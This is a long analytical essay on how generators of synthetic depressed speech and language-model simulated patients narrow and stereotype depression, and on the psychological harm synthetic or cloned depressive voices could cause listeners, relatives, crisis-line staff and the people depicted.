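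A filter can narrow the set further. According to the paper's text, DepressGEN is more likely to keep a sample when its detector assigns the speaker a higher probability of depression. Suppose half of the samples are conventional and get a probability of 0.9, while the other half are unusual and get 0.2. The program then keeps 90% of the conventional samples and 20% of the unusual ones, so conventional samples make up 82% of the final set. If the detector has learned a stereotype, the filter passes it on to any detector trained on that set.

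In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) used a comparable check on text. They worked with three clinical psychologists to create 12 simulated patients with scores from 5 to 40 on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. One language model writes sample therapy conversations for each patient, and a second estimates the patient's score from them. If the estimate is off by five points or more, the program writes new conversations.

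One of the simulated patients, Marco, has a severe score of 38. When other language models compared the finished patients, they sometimes judged him to be at lower risk than Linda, who scored 28, or Laura, who scored 23. Wang and colleagues suspect that his conversations lacked explicit cues, and they recommend more controlled prompting. But some severely ill people give few explicit cues, and trainees will get no practice with them if every severe simulated patient has to sound severe to a language model.

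#### Seven people at the severe end

A generator that learns from recordings depends on who is in them. Li and colleagues give the composition of DAIC-WOZ, the corpus behind DepFlow.

| | PHQ-8 score 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–19 | 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38 | 18 | 25 | 6 |
| Men | 48 | 28 | 25 | 1 |

The columns for 10 and above add up to 57 people, but the paper's text gives 56 with depression. A label correction mentioned in the paper may explain the difference. About 36% of the women and 25% of the men count as depressed, so a detector could gain a little accuracy just by associating women's voices with depression.

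The severe band contains seven people, only one of them a man. Li and colleagues may have trained DepFlow on even fewer severely depressed voices, because they excluded the 47 people in the official test set. They do not report how many of the seven were in that set, or whether the man was.

To balance the training data for detectors, they then increased the influence of these few speakers by generating 194 extra utterances for each speaker in the severe group, compared with 13 for each speaker in the healthiest group. If one of the severely depressed women had a cold on the day of her interview, her hoarseness could recur in 194 new sentences labelled as depressed.

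#### One prototype for everyone

Averaging removes variety even from a good sample. If one patient speaks faster than usual and another speaks slower by the same amount, their average pace is normal and describes neither of them. DepFlow averages the depression embeddings of everyone in a severity band into a prototype, which Li and colleagues describe as "abstracted from individual idiosyncrasies".

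Because the severity scale is built from prototypes, the part of the system that represents depression gives two people with a score of 18 the same 32 numbers, even if one mumbles and the other pauses. The paper's introduction, however, states that the synthetic speech of depressed speakers retains their "original depressive acoustic patterns". Some of these differences may return through a separate input for the speaker's own voice, since voice cloning also carries depressive traits.

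### Gloomy words and camouflaged depression

Li and colleagues built DepFlow to counter a stereotype about words. They used the language model DeepSeek R1 to label 9,234 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ training interviews as positive, neutral or negative.

| Speakers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 30.0% | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| Not depressed | 35.2% | 34.6% | 30.2% |

They conclude that sentiment in the corpus is "strongly coupled" with the diagnostic labels. Their chi-square test indicates that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but in a sample this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, is the square root of 38.03 / 9,234, or about 0.06, which is a weak association. The test also assumes that the utterances are independent, but they come from 107 people who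 contributed about 86 each.

A single negative sentence multiplies the odds that the speaker is depressed by 1.2 (36.2 / 30.2). A detector could still learn to rely on negative sentences, because a whole interview contains many of them. But the table is better evidence against the stereotype than for it, because nearly two thirds of what the depressed speakers said was neutral or positive.

People with camouflaged depression hide the illness behind neutral or cheerful words or behaviour. Li and colleagues assume that their voices still reveal it. Training on benign sentences in depressed-sounding voices improved their detectors, but the test used the ordinary DAIC-WOZ interviews rather than interviews with people known to hide their depression, so the result does not show that the detectors became better at finding such people.

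Real patients may also show the opposite mismatch. Earlier work by Su, Xu and colleagues suggested that depressed people may describe painful things in an unexpectedly calm voice. One explanation is that depression narrows the voice's emotional range whatever the subject. The group's *Investigating Acoustic-Textual Emotional Inconsistency Information for Automatic Depression Detection* (2024) studied telephone counselling sessions in China with 172 diagnosed patients and 100 healthy people, aged 12 to 45. Five people rated the emotion in each stretch of sound, and the researchers used a word list to rate the transcript. The paper reports that a detector became more accurate when it also took account of mismatches between the emotion in the voice and in the words.

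A woman with depression might tell her doctor in a matter-of-fact tone that she has stopped eating, and a listener who expects sad words to come with a sad voice might suspect her of lying. DepFlow's extra training data contains no example of this mismatch, because Li and colleagues excluded negative sentences from it. Other people may manage to sound cheerful as well as choose cheerful words, and then neither kind of mismatch would reveal their depression.

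### Culture, language, sex and age

Researchers often acknowledge that the signs of depression vary between groups. *IHearYou* (2025), for example, lists language, age, sex and recording channel among the factors that affect acoustic cues. The differences between groups are hard to measure because studies that compare two countries usually use different microphones in each.

In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise depression in recordings from Australia, the United States and Germany. The three collections had 60, 38 and 32 speakers respectively, half of them severely depressed and the other half healthy or only mildly depressed. The classifiers used pitch, loudness, voice quality and similar measures, but not the words. The researchers reported average recall, which is the mean of the percentages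 of each group correctly recognised. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Australian speakers | Other Australian speakers | 83.3% |
| American speakers | Other American speakers | 81.6% |
| German speakers | Other German speakers | 96.9% |
| All three collections | Other speakers from all three | 74.6% |
| American and German speakers | Australian speakers | 58.3% |
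| Australian and German speakers | American speakers | 55.3% |
| Australian and American speakers | German speakers | 50.0% |

The classifiers did little or no better than guessing on a country they had not been trained on. This could mean that depression sounds different in the three countries, but the collections also differed in equipment, depression questionnaire and task. The Australians answered open questions, the Americans had a clinical interview, and the Germans told stories to a computer. Alghowinem and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by adjusting the measurements for each speaker and each collection.

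The paper concludes from training on all three collections together that language and culture did not influence recognition. This conclusion is too strong, because a classifier trained this way can learn separate cues for each collection. The collections also all come from Western countries, and the paper calls for recordings from other cultures, such as Arabic ones.

In the cloning study by Polle and colleagues, a classifier trained on English recordings did somewhat better than chance on Japanese speakers, which provides some evidence from outside the West. Cummins and others also found that people with more severe depression spoke more slowly in several countries. A generator that slows speech therefore has more support across cultures than one that imitates everything about the speech of seven severely depressed people in one English-language corpus.

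Depression may also affect women's and men's voices differently. In the Portuguese study mentioned earlier, depressive symptoms were associated with lower voices in women but higher voices in men. If that pattern were general, a generator that lowered everyone's pitch would make men sound less like depressed men. DepFlow hardly changes pitch, but its severe prototype comes mostly or entirely from women's voices. Li and colleagues trained the encoder to remove the speaker's identity, which may also have removed some of the difference between the sexes. They do not report results for women and men separately.

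Evidence about age is even scarcer. The real speakers behind DepressGEN were all students, and the oldest person in Su and colleagues' collection was 45. Older people may pause more because of age, deafness or medication, so a detector that learned about pauses from students could mistake their pauses for depression. It could also miss depression in people whose speech had already been slow for years.

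It is also unclear how listeners' culture affects whether a voice sounds depressed to them. A patient who learned as a child to speak quietly to doctors might sound depressed to a doctor from another culture but normal to her sister. Researchers could test this by playing the same synthetic voices to listeners in several countries.

### Simulated patients who resemble one another

The best measurements of lost variety come from text-based simulated patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested 17 language models. Each model received a one-line description of a patient with a stated severity, such as moderate depression, and filled in the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires many times. The study compared these answers with those of real people who had the same total score, including a sample of 41,714 American adults.

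Holding the total constant separates variety from severity. The study measures how much two sets of answers, x and y, differ by adding up the gaps between them:

d = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₉ − y₉|.

For example, two people who answer the PHQ-9 with 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 both score 15, but they share only one symptom, and their answers differ by a total of 24 points (d = 24). Two people who answer 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 also score 15, but their answers differ by a total of only 2 points (d = 2).

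The simulated patients varied less than real people. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients from the same model. Across all the questionnaires for which the study could make a reliable estimate, the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 11. Patients entering a depression trial in rural China, all aged 60 or older, also varied far more than the simulated patients.

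The models gave their simulated patients nearly every symptom at a middling level. At the same PHQ-9 totals, at least 99% of the simulated patients had all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 47 to 62% of real people. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 21% of the simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same totals. The models thus exaggerated how common typical symptoms are and largely left out one that seems atypical.

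*The Average Patient* explains this by hypothesizing that a model given only the illness and its severity answers each question at the level that seems typical of that illness at that severity. For moderate depression, that might be a 2 on all nine questions, for a total of 18. Real patients with moderate depression score 10 to 14 because most of them lack some symptoms.

The observed totals roughly fit. For patients described as mildly, moderately, moderately severely or severely depressed, the models gave median totals of 12, 17, 21 and 25. The first three each fall one band too high, so these patients are exaggerated as well as stereotyped. Some of the excess may come from the wording, because a model can treat "mild depression" as a diagnosis, for which the usual threshold is 10.

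#### Compared with people who pretend

*The Average Patient* also compares the models with people who imitate illness. The data on people came from a study in which university students completed a 20-question form about trauma symptoms. Of these students, 69 had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but had a reason to pretend. The experimenters told this last group that an injury would earn them a tuition discount and that nobody would find out.

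Students pretending to be injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference small enough to be chance. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. The pretenders left out about as many symptoms as the injured students did, while the models claimed nearly all of them. Instructions to pretend raised the totals of 15 of the 17 models but not those of the students.

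This comparison concerns trauma after an injury, not depression, and the groups were small. Participants also ticked boxes, which is easier to vary than a voice. In the experiment on feigned depression described earlier, healthy volunteers could all use the same obvious strategy of slowing down. Nobody has compared how much voices vary among human pretenders with how much they vary when produced by a speech generator.

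#### A different stereotype in conversation

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used seven language models to simulate patients in two systems for training counsellors, then compared the conversations with ones between people. The simulated patients hardly resembled the slow, gloomy figure described above. Their messages averaged 64 to 319 words, depending on the system and model, while the human ones averaged 18. They also used a wider vocabulary, and its range varied little from one simulated patient to another.

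The simulated patients also recovered quickly. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the real people were still describing their problems without much reflection, but most simulated patients had moved on by about the third turn. Their gloom gave way to positive statements soon afterwards. Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated patients, and their majority choices agreed with the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished, too reflective and too quick to propose solutions.

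A trainee who practised on these patients might learn to expect depressed people to explain themselves well and improve within minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because Hoang and colleagues could not use real therapy sessions, for privacy reasons. They instead compared the patients with actors and crowdworkers portraying or discussing depression, who may have stereotypes of their own.

Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 the single-word prompt "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app and half through the developer interface (*Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*). Of the people in the videos, 88% appeared to be between 20 and 30 years old, 98% were alone, and 96% looked down. Hoodies, windows and rain appeared repeatedly.

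The voices did not match these pictures. The narrators spoke briskly, at about four words a second, and their wording was mildly positive on average. Although the app and the developer interface used the same underlying model, 78% of the app's videos moved towards hope or relief, compared with 14% of the developer interface's. The stereotype therefore depends partly on the company's product choices. Flathers and colleagues tested only one generator and one prompt, but their result suggests that a stereotyped depiction of depression need not include a slow, flat voice.

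#### Plausible one at a time

Clinicians usually judge simulated patients individually, so they can easily miss how alike the patients are. Two psychologists who had not helped to design TalkDep talked to all 12 of its simulated patients and rated them 3.92 out of 5 on average for realism and related qualities. Each simulated patient had at most four key symptoms, because real patients rarely have them all.

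When *The Average Patient* gave the TalkDep descriptions to seven language models, the median variety in the simulated patients' PHQ-9 answers was only 41% of that among real people with the same total scores. In interviews, 81 to 100% of the simulated patients with at least moderate depression appeared to have all eight symptoms, compared with 45 to 80% of real people. Even when a description names four symptoms, a language model can add the other four. The study did not use TalkDep's sample conversations, so the complete system may do better.

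### From uniform voices to missed patients

Stereotyped synthetic voices could create a feedback loop. If generators produce similar depressed voices, and detectors and trainees learn from them, both may overlook patients who sound different. Later recordings would then include fewer of those patients, and generators trained on those recordings would produce an even narrower range of voices.

A 58-year-old bus driver with a PHQ-9 score of 17 might sleep three hours a night and have lost interest in everything, yet talk quickly and joke with his doctor. DepressGEN would not produce a voice like his, because it slows speech down. DepFlow could give a synthetic patient his jokes, but in a voice shaped by the average for his score. Generators therefore probably underrepresent patients like him, though no one has measured how much synthetic depressed voices vary compared with real patients' voices.

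Synthetic speech can in turn affect the detectors trained on it. *The Average Patient* reports that a screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate, and its estimated probabilities less reliable, than one trained on real people with the same total scores, although the model used questionnaire answers rather than speech. In the DepressGEN and DepFlow studies, detectors improved when researchers added synthetic speech to real recordings. These results are compatible because replacing real patients' data is riskier than adding to it.

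Detection can also improve overall while getting worse for people like the bus driver. Suppose that 70 of 100 depressed people sound conventional and 30 do not, and that a detector finds 60% of each group, or 60 people in total. After training on synthetic speech, it finds 80% of the conventional group and 40% of the other. The total rises to 68, but the number found in the unconventional group falls from 18 to 12. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report results that could rule this out.

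Testing on simulated patients would make such a loss harder to notice. In *The Average Patient*, software interviewed simulated patients and recorded whether each symptom was present. When the patients had real symptom profiles, about 19% of the symptoms were absent. The software was correct for about 96 to 98% of symptoms, while a program that always answered "present" would have been correct for about 81%. When the patients had only a stated severity, almost no symptoms were absent, so the test could not distinguish the software from that program.

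Stereotypes could also spread through trainees. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients changed their measured skills, which suggests that trainees could also pick up a simulator's mistakes. But trainees meet real patients too, and their teachers can tell them what the software leaves out. No study has tested whether practice with uniform patients makes trainees more likely to overlook someone like the bus driver. Bossio-Botero and colleagues intended their spoken patients for training clinicians but have not yet tested any effect on trainees.

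The last step in the loop, from missed patients back to the data, depends on where researchers get their labels. If they use only patients whom clinicians or detectors have already identified, the bus driver will be missing from the next corpus. In DAIC-WOZ, however, the labels come from a questionnaire that the speakers filled in themselves. His score of 17 would count as depressed however cheerful he sounded, and that would break the loop. A filter like the one in DepressGEN carries the greater risk, because it uses a detector's output to select the voices used to train the next detector.

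### Breaking stereotypes on purpose

DepFlow shows that synthetic speech can also work against a stereotype. Training data contains few depressed people saying cheerful things, and a generator can supply thousands of examples without anyone having to hide their illness. After training on such examples, one of the three detectors identified considerably more of the depressed participants. If it did so by relying less on gloomy words, this would help depressed people who do not complain. However, the training could also replace a stereotype about what depressed people say with one about how they sound.

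A simplified patient can also be useful in teaching. Medical students learn the typical course of a disease before the exceptions, and a clear example of slow, quiet speech might help them notice it in a clinic. Simplified examples become a problem if students never go on to learn the exceptions.

Telling a language model to be more varied helps only a little. *The Average Patient* tested several changes with seven models and measured how varied the PHQ-9 answers were, as a percentage of the variety among real people with the same total scores.

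| What the model received | Median variety |
|---|---|
| A one-line description with a severity | 16% |
| The same, with a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| The same, with a biography instead of the reminder | 23% |
| A target total and five real people's answers | 48% |

Larger models did not reliably do better, and none of the 52 configurations exceeded 57%. A biography includes a job and a family but doesn't specify which symptoms the model should leave out.

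Interviews improved more when each simulated patient received one real person's symptom profile as private background, so the model only had to put the answers into words. This restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original profiles. Profiles generated by a statistical model of real answers gave similar results, which would help where researchers cannot share individual data.

Bossio-Botero and colleagues also used profiles, but they generated the symptom scores at random and made some patients guarded and others cooperative. Their software rejected combinations it classified as implausible, such as strong suicidal thoughts without a strongly depressed mood. These checks prevent nonsensical profiles, but they can exclude rare patients whom a clinician should be able to recognise.

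The equivalent for speech would be to copy the traits of many individual patients instead of their average. DepFlow's encoder already produces a separate embedding for each recording, so a generator could use these to give two patients with the same score different voices. Li and colleagues chose prototypes because individual embeddings vary irregularly and are harder to control. Individual embeddings would also reveal more about the people recorded, because they retain much of the speaker's identity.

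## Psychological harm to listeners and patients

Copying individual patients' voices would make synthetic voices more varied, but a patient might then hear a voice much like her own describing symptoms she never had. She might not be bothered, or she might stop confiding in her doctor. Li and colleagues name psychological harm as a risk of DepFlow, but they did not test how people react to its speech.

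### When distress counts as harm

Hutiri and colleagues define a harm as a negative outcome that involves damage to people or the loss of something they value. Brief sadness does not meet this definition by itself. People choose to listen to sad songs, and a student who feels low for ten minutes after a practice interview has lost nothing. Distress becomes psychological harm when it is severe or lasts long enough to disrupt someone's life, for instance by ruining their sleep, keeping them from treatment or bringing on an episode of depression. The boundary is unclear, since a woman who believes for twenty minutes that her brother is about to kill himself has suffered harm by most people's standards, even if she sleeps well that night.

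Offence is usually milder than psychological harm. A man with depression might find a comedian's synthetic "depressed voice" tasteless and soon forget it. Financial and legal losses are also separate from psychological harm, though they can lead to it. An insurer that pays a false claim loses only money, but a mother who loses custody of her son because of an altered voicemail suffers a legal injury, and her grief may then make her ill.

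Synthetic depressive speech could distress people by how it sounds, by deceiving them, or by how it depicts someone. Revealing that the voice is synthetic would help more in some of these cases than in others.

| Source of the distress | Example | Effect of revealing that the voice is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The sound | An annotator, paid to label recordings, spends weeks listening to slow, flat voices | Possibly none |
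| The deception | A sister believes a cloned message in which her brother says he can't go on | Ends the immediate fear, but may leave anger or distrust |
| The depiction | A man's colleagues hear a message in his voice, altered to make him sound depressed | Helps only if everyone who heard the message finds out |

### Whether a depressed voice lowers a listener's mood

Tone of voice can change a listener's mood even when the words are neutral. In *Mood Contagion*, Neumann and Strack (2000) had people listen to a philosophical text read in a slightly happy or slightly sad voice, and told them to expect a comprehension test. The listeners' moods shifted towards the reader's. People who had to repeat the text aloud also imitated the reader's tone without being told to, which suggests that moods may spread through imitation. However, a slightly sad voice is very different from a depressed patient's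 speech, and a shift in mood falls well short of harm.

For *Depression and the Response of Others* (1976), James Coyne had 45 female students each talk on the phone for 20 minutes with a stranger, who was a depressed outpatient, an outpatient without depression or someone who was not a patient. Students who had talked to a depressed patient felt more depressed, anxious and hostile afterwards, and were less willing to have further contact with that person. Coyne proposed that such reactions keep depression going. In his account, other people offer comfort at first, then tire of the depressed person's low mood and withdraw, and the depressed person shows more distress to try to win back their support.

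Later tests gave mixed results. *The Impact of Repeated Exposure and Depressive Symptom Improvement on Others* (Granda-Gage, 1995) describes two failed replications. In one, by King and Heller (1984), people who talked to clinically depressed patients neither felt worse nor rejected them. A review by Gurtman found that the other person's mood dropped in five of seven studies, and that the evidence of rejection was more consistent. The drop in mood may not be specific to depression. In a study by Boswell and Murray (1981), people also felt worse after listening to taped interviews with patients who had schizophrenia.

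Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance threshold, a researcher needs about

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With 15 people per group, as in Coyne's study, d would have to be about 1. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large, so a study of this size would usually miss a moderate effect. When a small study does find a significant effect, it also tends to exaggerate its size.

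The results also depend on who plays the depressed person. Granda-Gage cites a review by Marcus and Nardone (1992), which found the strongest support for Coyne's theory in studies that used actors or people who were close to each other. Short conversations between strangers gave more mixed results. All but the most severely depressed patients can sometimes behave normally for a few minutes, whereas an actor can show the symptoms every time.

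In Granda-Gage's experiment, seventy-five female students visited a laboratory three times and watched a ten-minute video of an actress each time. One group saw her play a depressed woman who stayed the same, another saw a depressed woman who gradually improved, and the third saw a woman without depression. Every clinician who watched a "depressed" video diagnosed a major depressive episode. The students felt worse after watching the depressed woman and were less willing to meet her. By the third visit, they reacted less negatively to the woman who was improving than to the one who was not. But the improving woman showed five symptoms in her last video, while the other showed nine, so the students may have responded to the milder symptoms rather than to the improvement.

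A speech generator resembles the actress more than it resembles a patient. In *Expressivity and Speech Synthesis*, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024) classify depression as a long-term condition that becomes audible only at certain moments. DepFlow applies its severity setting throughout a sentence, and a user can apply it to every sentence. An hour of such speech might therefore affect a listener more than an hour with a patient. This is only an inference, because the students in Granda-Gage's study also saw the actress's face and heard her describe her symptoms.

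In *Paralanguage and the Interpersonal Impact of Dysphoria* (1986), 30 female students talked on the phone for 15 minutes with other female students. Half of these partners were in a low mood, and the other half had different psychological problems. The students rejected the partners with low mood more when those partners spoke softly and flatly and paused for a long time before a long turn, but also when their loudness and pitch varied over the conversation. Both patterns could occur in someone who sounds flat in each sentence but grows quieter as the call goes on.

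These are nearly the same traits that researchers try to give synthetic voices. But the study measured rejection, and only 15 speakers had a low mood. People who speak softly may also say gloomier things, and their words could have put the listeners off. Researchers could use a speech generator to lengthen the pauses without changing the words, more exactly than any human speaker could.

### Whether the effect lasts

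Most laboratory studies measure mood within minutes, so they cannot show whether anyone still feels worse the next day. *The Contagion of Psychopathology across Different Psychiatric Disorders* notes that a meta-analysis by Joiner and Katz included many laboratory studies of low mood, some of which had people listen to tape recordings of depressed speakers. That makes the meta-analysis relevant to synthetic speech, but averaging sadness felt after a tape with symptoms that develop over months gives little information about either.

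Studies of college roommates follow people for longer. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* found no link between the symptoms of new roommates who had not already known each other. Later in the autumn, each extra unit on a roommate's symptom score was associated with a 0.12-unit increase in the student's own score. The increase was 0.25 units in close pairs, so a student whose roommate scored 8 units higher would score about 2 units higher. Distant pairs showed no significant link.

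Similar symptoms do not prove that one person affected the other. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* describes two other explanations, that people choose friends who resemble them and that friends share surroundings that affect them both. New roommates who don't know each other have not chosen each other for their moods. Roommates share a noisy corridor and the same exam weeks whether or not they are close, but symptoms were not linked between roommates who barely spoke. Close roommates may still have more in common than distant ones, such as a course or a group of friends.

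Random assignment gives stronger evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Risk Factor for Depression Can Be 'Contagious'* describes a study of 103 pairs of first-year students whose college had assigned them to rooms at random. Students whose roommates had a way of thinking that makes people vulnerable to depression tended to become more vulnerable themselves, while those with less vulnerable roommates became less so. Both changes were still present after six months. The study found that a risk factor for depression can spread between roommates, but it did not show that depression itself can.

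Studies of adolescents differ on whether mental disorders spread between peers. Smithsonian Magazine describes an observational study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that suggested they could, although it could not establish cause. Pacific Standard's *Spreading Healthy Moods Through Adolescents' Social Networks* describes a study that found healthy moods spread between friends but depressive symptoms did not. Depressed adolescents with ten healthy friends were twice as likely to recover within 6 to 12 months as those with three. The researchers suggested that depressed people withdraw from others and so influence them less.

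A synthetic voice does not withdraw, and an app could play one at any hour, so this protection might not apply. However, the roommate effect appeared only in close pairs, and few people are likely to feel close to a recording. Living with someone for months also involves far more than hearing their voice. These studies make it plausible that a depressed voice could lower someone's mood for a while, but they give little reason to expect a short recording to cause lasting illness in a healthy stranger.

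#### Long exposure and vulnerable listeners

Annotators could hear far more of this speech than most people. DepFlow's 194 extra utterances per speaker would total 1,358 for the seven severely depressed speakers in DAIC-WOZ. Checking them all would take less than two hours if each lasts five seconds, but a company that pays people to rate such voices all day would expose them to much more. Granda-Gage describes an experiment by Winer and others (1981) in which people reacted more negatively to a depressed person after two encounters than after one, and more negatively when the person had not improved. An annotator might hear hundreds of speakers and never hear one improve. However, the participants only read descriptions of the person, so the study is indirect evidence about voices.

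Listeners who are depressed might be more vulnerable. *Emotional Contagion in the Online Depression Community* (Tang, Yu and Yao, 2021) analysed messages from 1,548 users of a Chinese online forum about depression. The emotions in the replies users received affected their own. When negative emotions spread, the replies contained more hopelessness and fear, but positive emotions spread more easily. The study covered written messages and did not compare forum members with people who had no depression, but it suggests that a despairing voice may affect depressed listeners through its words as well as its sound.

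### Whether listeners must believe the speaker is real

No published experiment appears to have measured people's mood before and after they heard synthetic depressive speech. The tests of DepFlow, DepressGEN and the cloned voices described earlier used software rather than human listeners.

Older experiments suggest that people don't always have to believe a depressed speaker is real to be affected by her. In *The interpersonal response to depression*, Franche (1986) asked participants to imagine talking to a depressed woman, either as a stranger or as her best friend. Some watched two actresses play the conversation, and others read a description of it. The depressed character lowered participants' moods even though they were only imagining that they knew her. People also cry at films when they recognise the actors, and psychologists routinely use film clips of sad people to induce sadness.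 *The Contagion of Psychopathology across Different Psychiatric Disorders* reports that viewers describe themselves as "downhearted" and "distressed" after watching such clips.

But none of these studies compared people who believed a speaker was real with people who knew otherwise, and belief might still make the effect stronger. Belief probably also matters more for a frightening message than for a sad tone. If a flat voice lowers mood through imitation, as Neumann and Strack's results suggest, it could do so whether it belongs to a person or a machine. A sister's fear for her brother depends on believing that he is in danger, and it should fade quickly once she hears his real voice on the phone.

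People can tell AI-generated voices from real ones only slightly better than chance, so many listeners would not realise that an unlabelled voice was synthetic, and it would often affect them as a real one does.

### Relatives and crisis-line staff who are deceived

Relatives are most likely to recognise a cloned voice and to care about what it says. In the written version of Franche's study, participants who imagined the depressed woman as their best friend felt worse than those who imagined her as a stranger, but were less inclined to reject her. If families react the same way, a cloned message would hurt relatives more than strangers and make them more eager to help, which a deceiver could exploit. However, the participants only imagined the friendship, and the study's videos did not successfully convey closeness.

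The distress may continue after the victim learns that the message was fake. A woman who receives a fake message in her brother's voice might be relieved when she reaches him, then furious, and later hesitate whenever he leaves her a voice message. If he has attempted suicide before, the message could make her relive the distress of that attempt. A family without that history might treat the same recording as a cruel prank and recover within a day. Both reactions are reasonable to expect, but researchers have not yet studied victims closely enough to say how common either is.

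Crisis-line staff have to treat every caller as real, and they often don't find out what happens afterwards. If a synthetic voice describes a plan to die and the call then ends, the volunteer who answered may go home believing that a person is dead. Unlike a relative, who can call the person being imitated, the volunteer has no one to call. Learning later that the caller was a machine might reassure the volunteer, but staff who hear of such hoaxes may also come to doubt callers in genuine distress.

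### Patients and people made to sound ill

Synthetic speech can also harm people who never hear it, if others do. One risk for people with depression is self-stigma, or applying society's prejudices about an illness to oneself. In *SSR*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the psychologist Patrick Corrigan's four-step model of self-stigma, in which a person becomes aware of a stereotype, agrees with it, applies it to themselves and is harmed as a result.

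The bus driver who jokes with his doctor despite a PHQ-9 score of 17 knows that some people consider depression a weakness (awareness). He starts to think they may be right (agreement), decides that he must be weak too (application), and loses the confidence to ask for help (harm). A caricatured synthetic voice in an online video might introduce him to a stereotype or make a familiar one more convincing. A recording of his own voice, altered to sound slow and hopeless, could push him straight towards application because he might hear himself as the stereotype.

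Under the model, thinking the stereotype is nonsense could also protect a patient, since the recording may annoy him without changing how he sees himself. The same recording could therefore hurt one patient but not another, so an average across all patients could hide serious harm to a few.

Self-stigma is hard to detect from what people say. Lan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label signs of it, such as self-blame or denial, in conversations about mental health. Self-stigma appeared more often when people discussed relationships or identity than when they discussed education or health. Eleven volunteers with a background in psychology then judged 1,783 turns of conversation, with about 81% agreement. A study of harm would therefore need to ask patients about self-stigma directly instead of inferring it from their words.

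#### Hearing one's own voice

There is no direct evidence on how patients react to a synthetic version of their own voice made to sound depressed. Many people dislike even an ordinary recording of themselves. For someone who has recovered, a slower and flatter version might also bring back memories of being unable to work or get out of bed. Another patient might find it encouraging to hear how different she sounds now. If a clinic wanted to use this synthetic speech, it would matter whether the patient had asked to hear it and whether she could stop the playback.

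#### When others believe it

A recording that wrongly presents someone as depressed can change how other people treat that person. In the studies by Coyne and Granda-Gage, listeners were less willing to spend time with someone who seemed depressed. Colleagues might likewise stop inviting the person to lunch, or a manager might give an important project to someone else. Others might respond with kindness, which could be awkward but would do little harm. A recording can also harm someone who does have depression, since it may reveal an illness she had kept private or suggest a relapse that has not happened.

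Subtle changes to a voice recording, such as an altered voicemail, are hard to refute. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller make the same point about altering a politician's voice so that he sounds older than he is. If someone only slows a woman's speech in a recording, she may have to keep telling friends that she is fine, which may not reassure them because people with depression often say the same.

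The best-documented distress among people depicted in deepfakes comes from sexual images. In 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in HuffPost about a fake pornographic video that used her face. She described going to hospital with palpitations and anxiety, and said that she had censored herself since. Strangers had also published her phone number and sent her threats, so the video was only part of the abuse. Her account is indirect evidence about fake depressive speech, because being made to sound ill is humiliating in a different way and may attract sympathy instead of threats. But it shows that a fake recording can harm the person depicted even when they know it is fake, because other people still react to it.

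Cloned voices of the dead can distress their families even when no one is deceived. A parent who came across a clone of their murdered child, as in the videos that Hutiri and colleagues listed, would know at once that it was fake. So would a widow who heard her late husband's voice explain in a flat tone why he had killed himself. An "AI-generated" label would do little to help either of them.

### What disclosed simulation offers

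The argument for synthetic patients is based on the harm that training can do to real ones. A student who asks clumsily about suicidal thoughts, for example, may upset a patient who has them. Without simulated patients, Bossio-Botero and colleagues' study would have required four real patients to describe their worst symptoms to five strangers each.

Trained actors can also spare patients this, so software is mainly better because it costs less and is available at any hour. Actors can be tired after playing despair all afternoon, and students may hesitate to ask them to start again. The randomised study of novice counsellors mentioned earlier gives some evidence that software improves training, but it does not show whether the counsellors' later patients felt better.

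Simulated patients may also be too cooperative to give students good practice. Lan and colleagues tried to make text-based patients more realistic by training language models to write a private monologue before each reply. For instance, a patient might think that depression is a sign of weakness and then change the subject. The researchers scored the models out of 100 on whether they showed self-stigma in conversations that called for it and not in others. The best model scored 59, up from 53 before training. Its score for neutral conversations rose from 44 to 64, but its score for conversations that should trigger self-stigma fell from 62 to 54. Training had mostly taught the model to show less self-stigma, so students would still get unreliable practice with patients who are ashamed of their illness.

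A synthetic voice that sounds depressed may distress listeners even when they know it is synthetic. For example, a student who has lost a friend to suicide could be shaken by an hour with Katrina, the simulated patient with suicidal thoughts. A teacher can warn students about the subject, let them stop, and talk to them afterwards. With those precautions, the risk to students seems small compared with the distress that beginners could cause real patients.

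### What a direct experiment would measure

To test the effect of sound alone, an experiment could use a single synthetic voice reading neutral sentences. Half of the participants would hear an ordinary version, and half would hear one with longer pauses, lower volume and less variation in pitch. Researchers would tell some participants in each half that the voice was synthetic and the others that it belonged to a person, then explain the deception at the end. If the depressive version lowered mood equally regardless of what participants believed, belief would not matter much. If it lowered mood only among people who thought the speaker was real, a clear label could prevent most of the effect.

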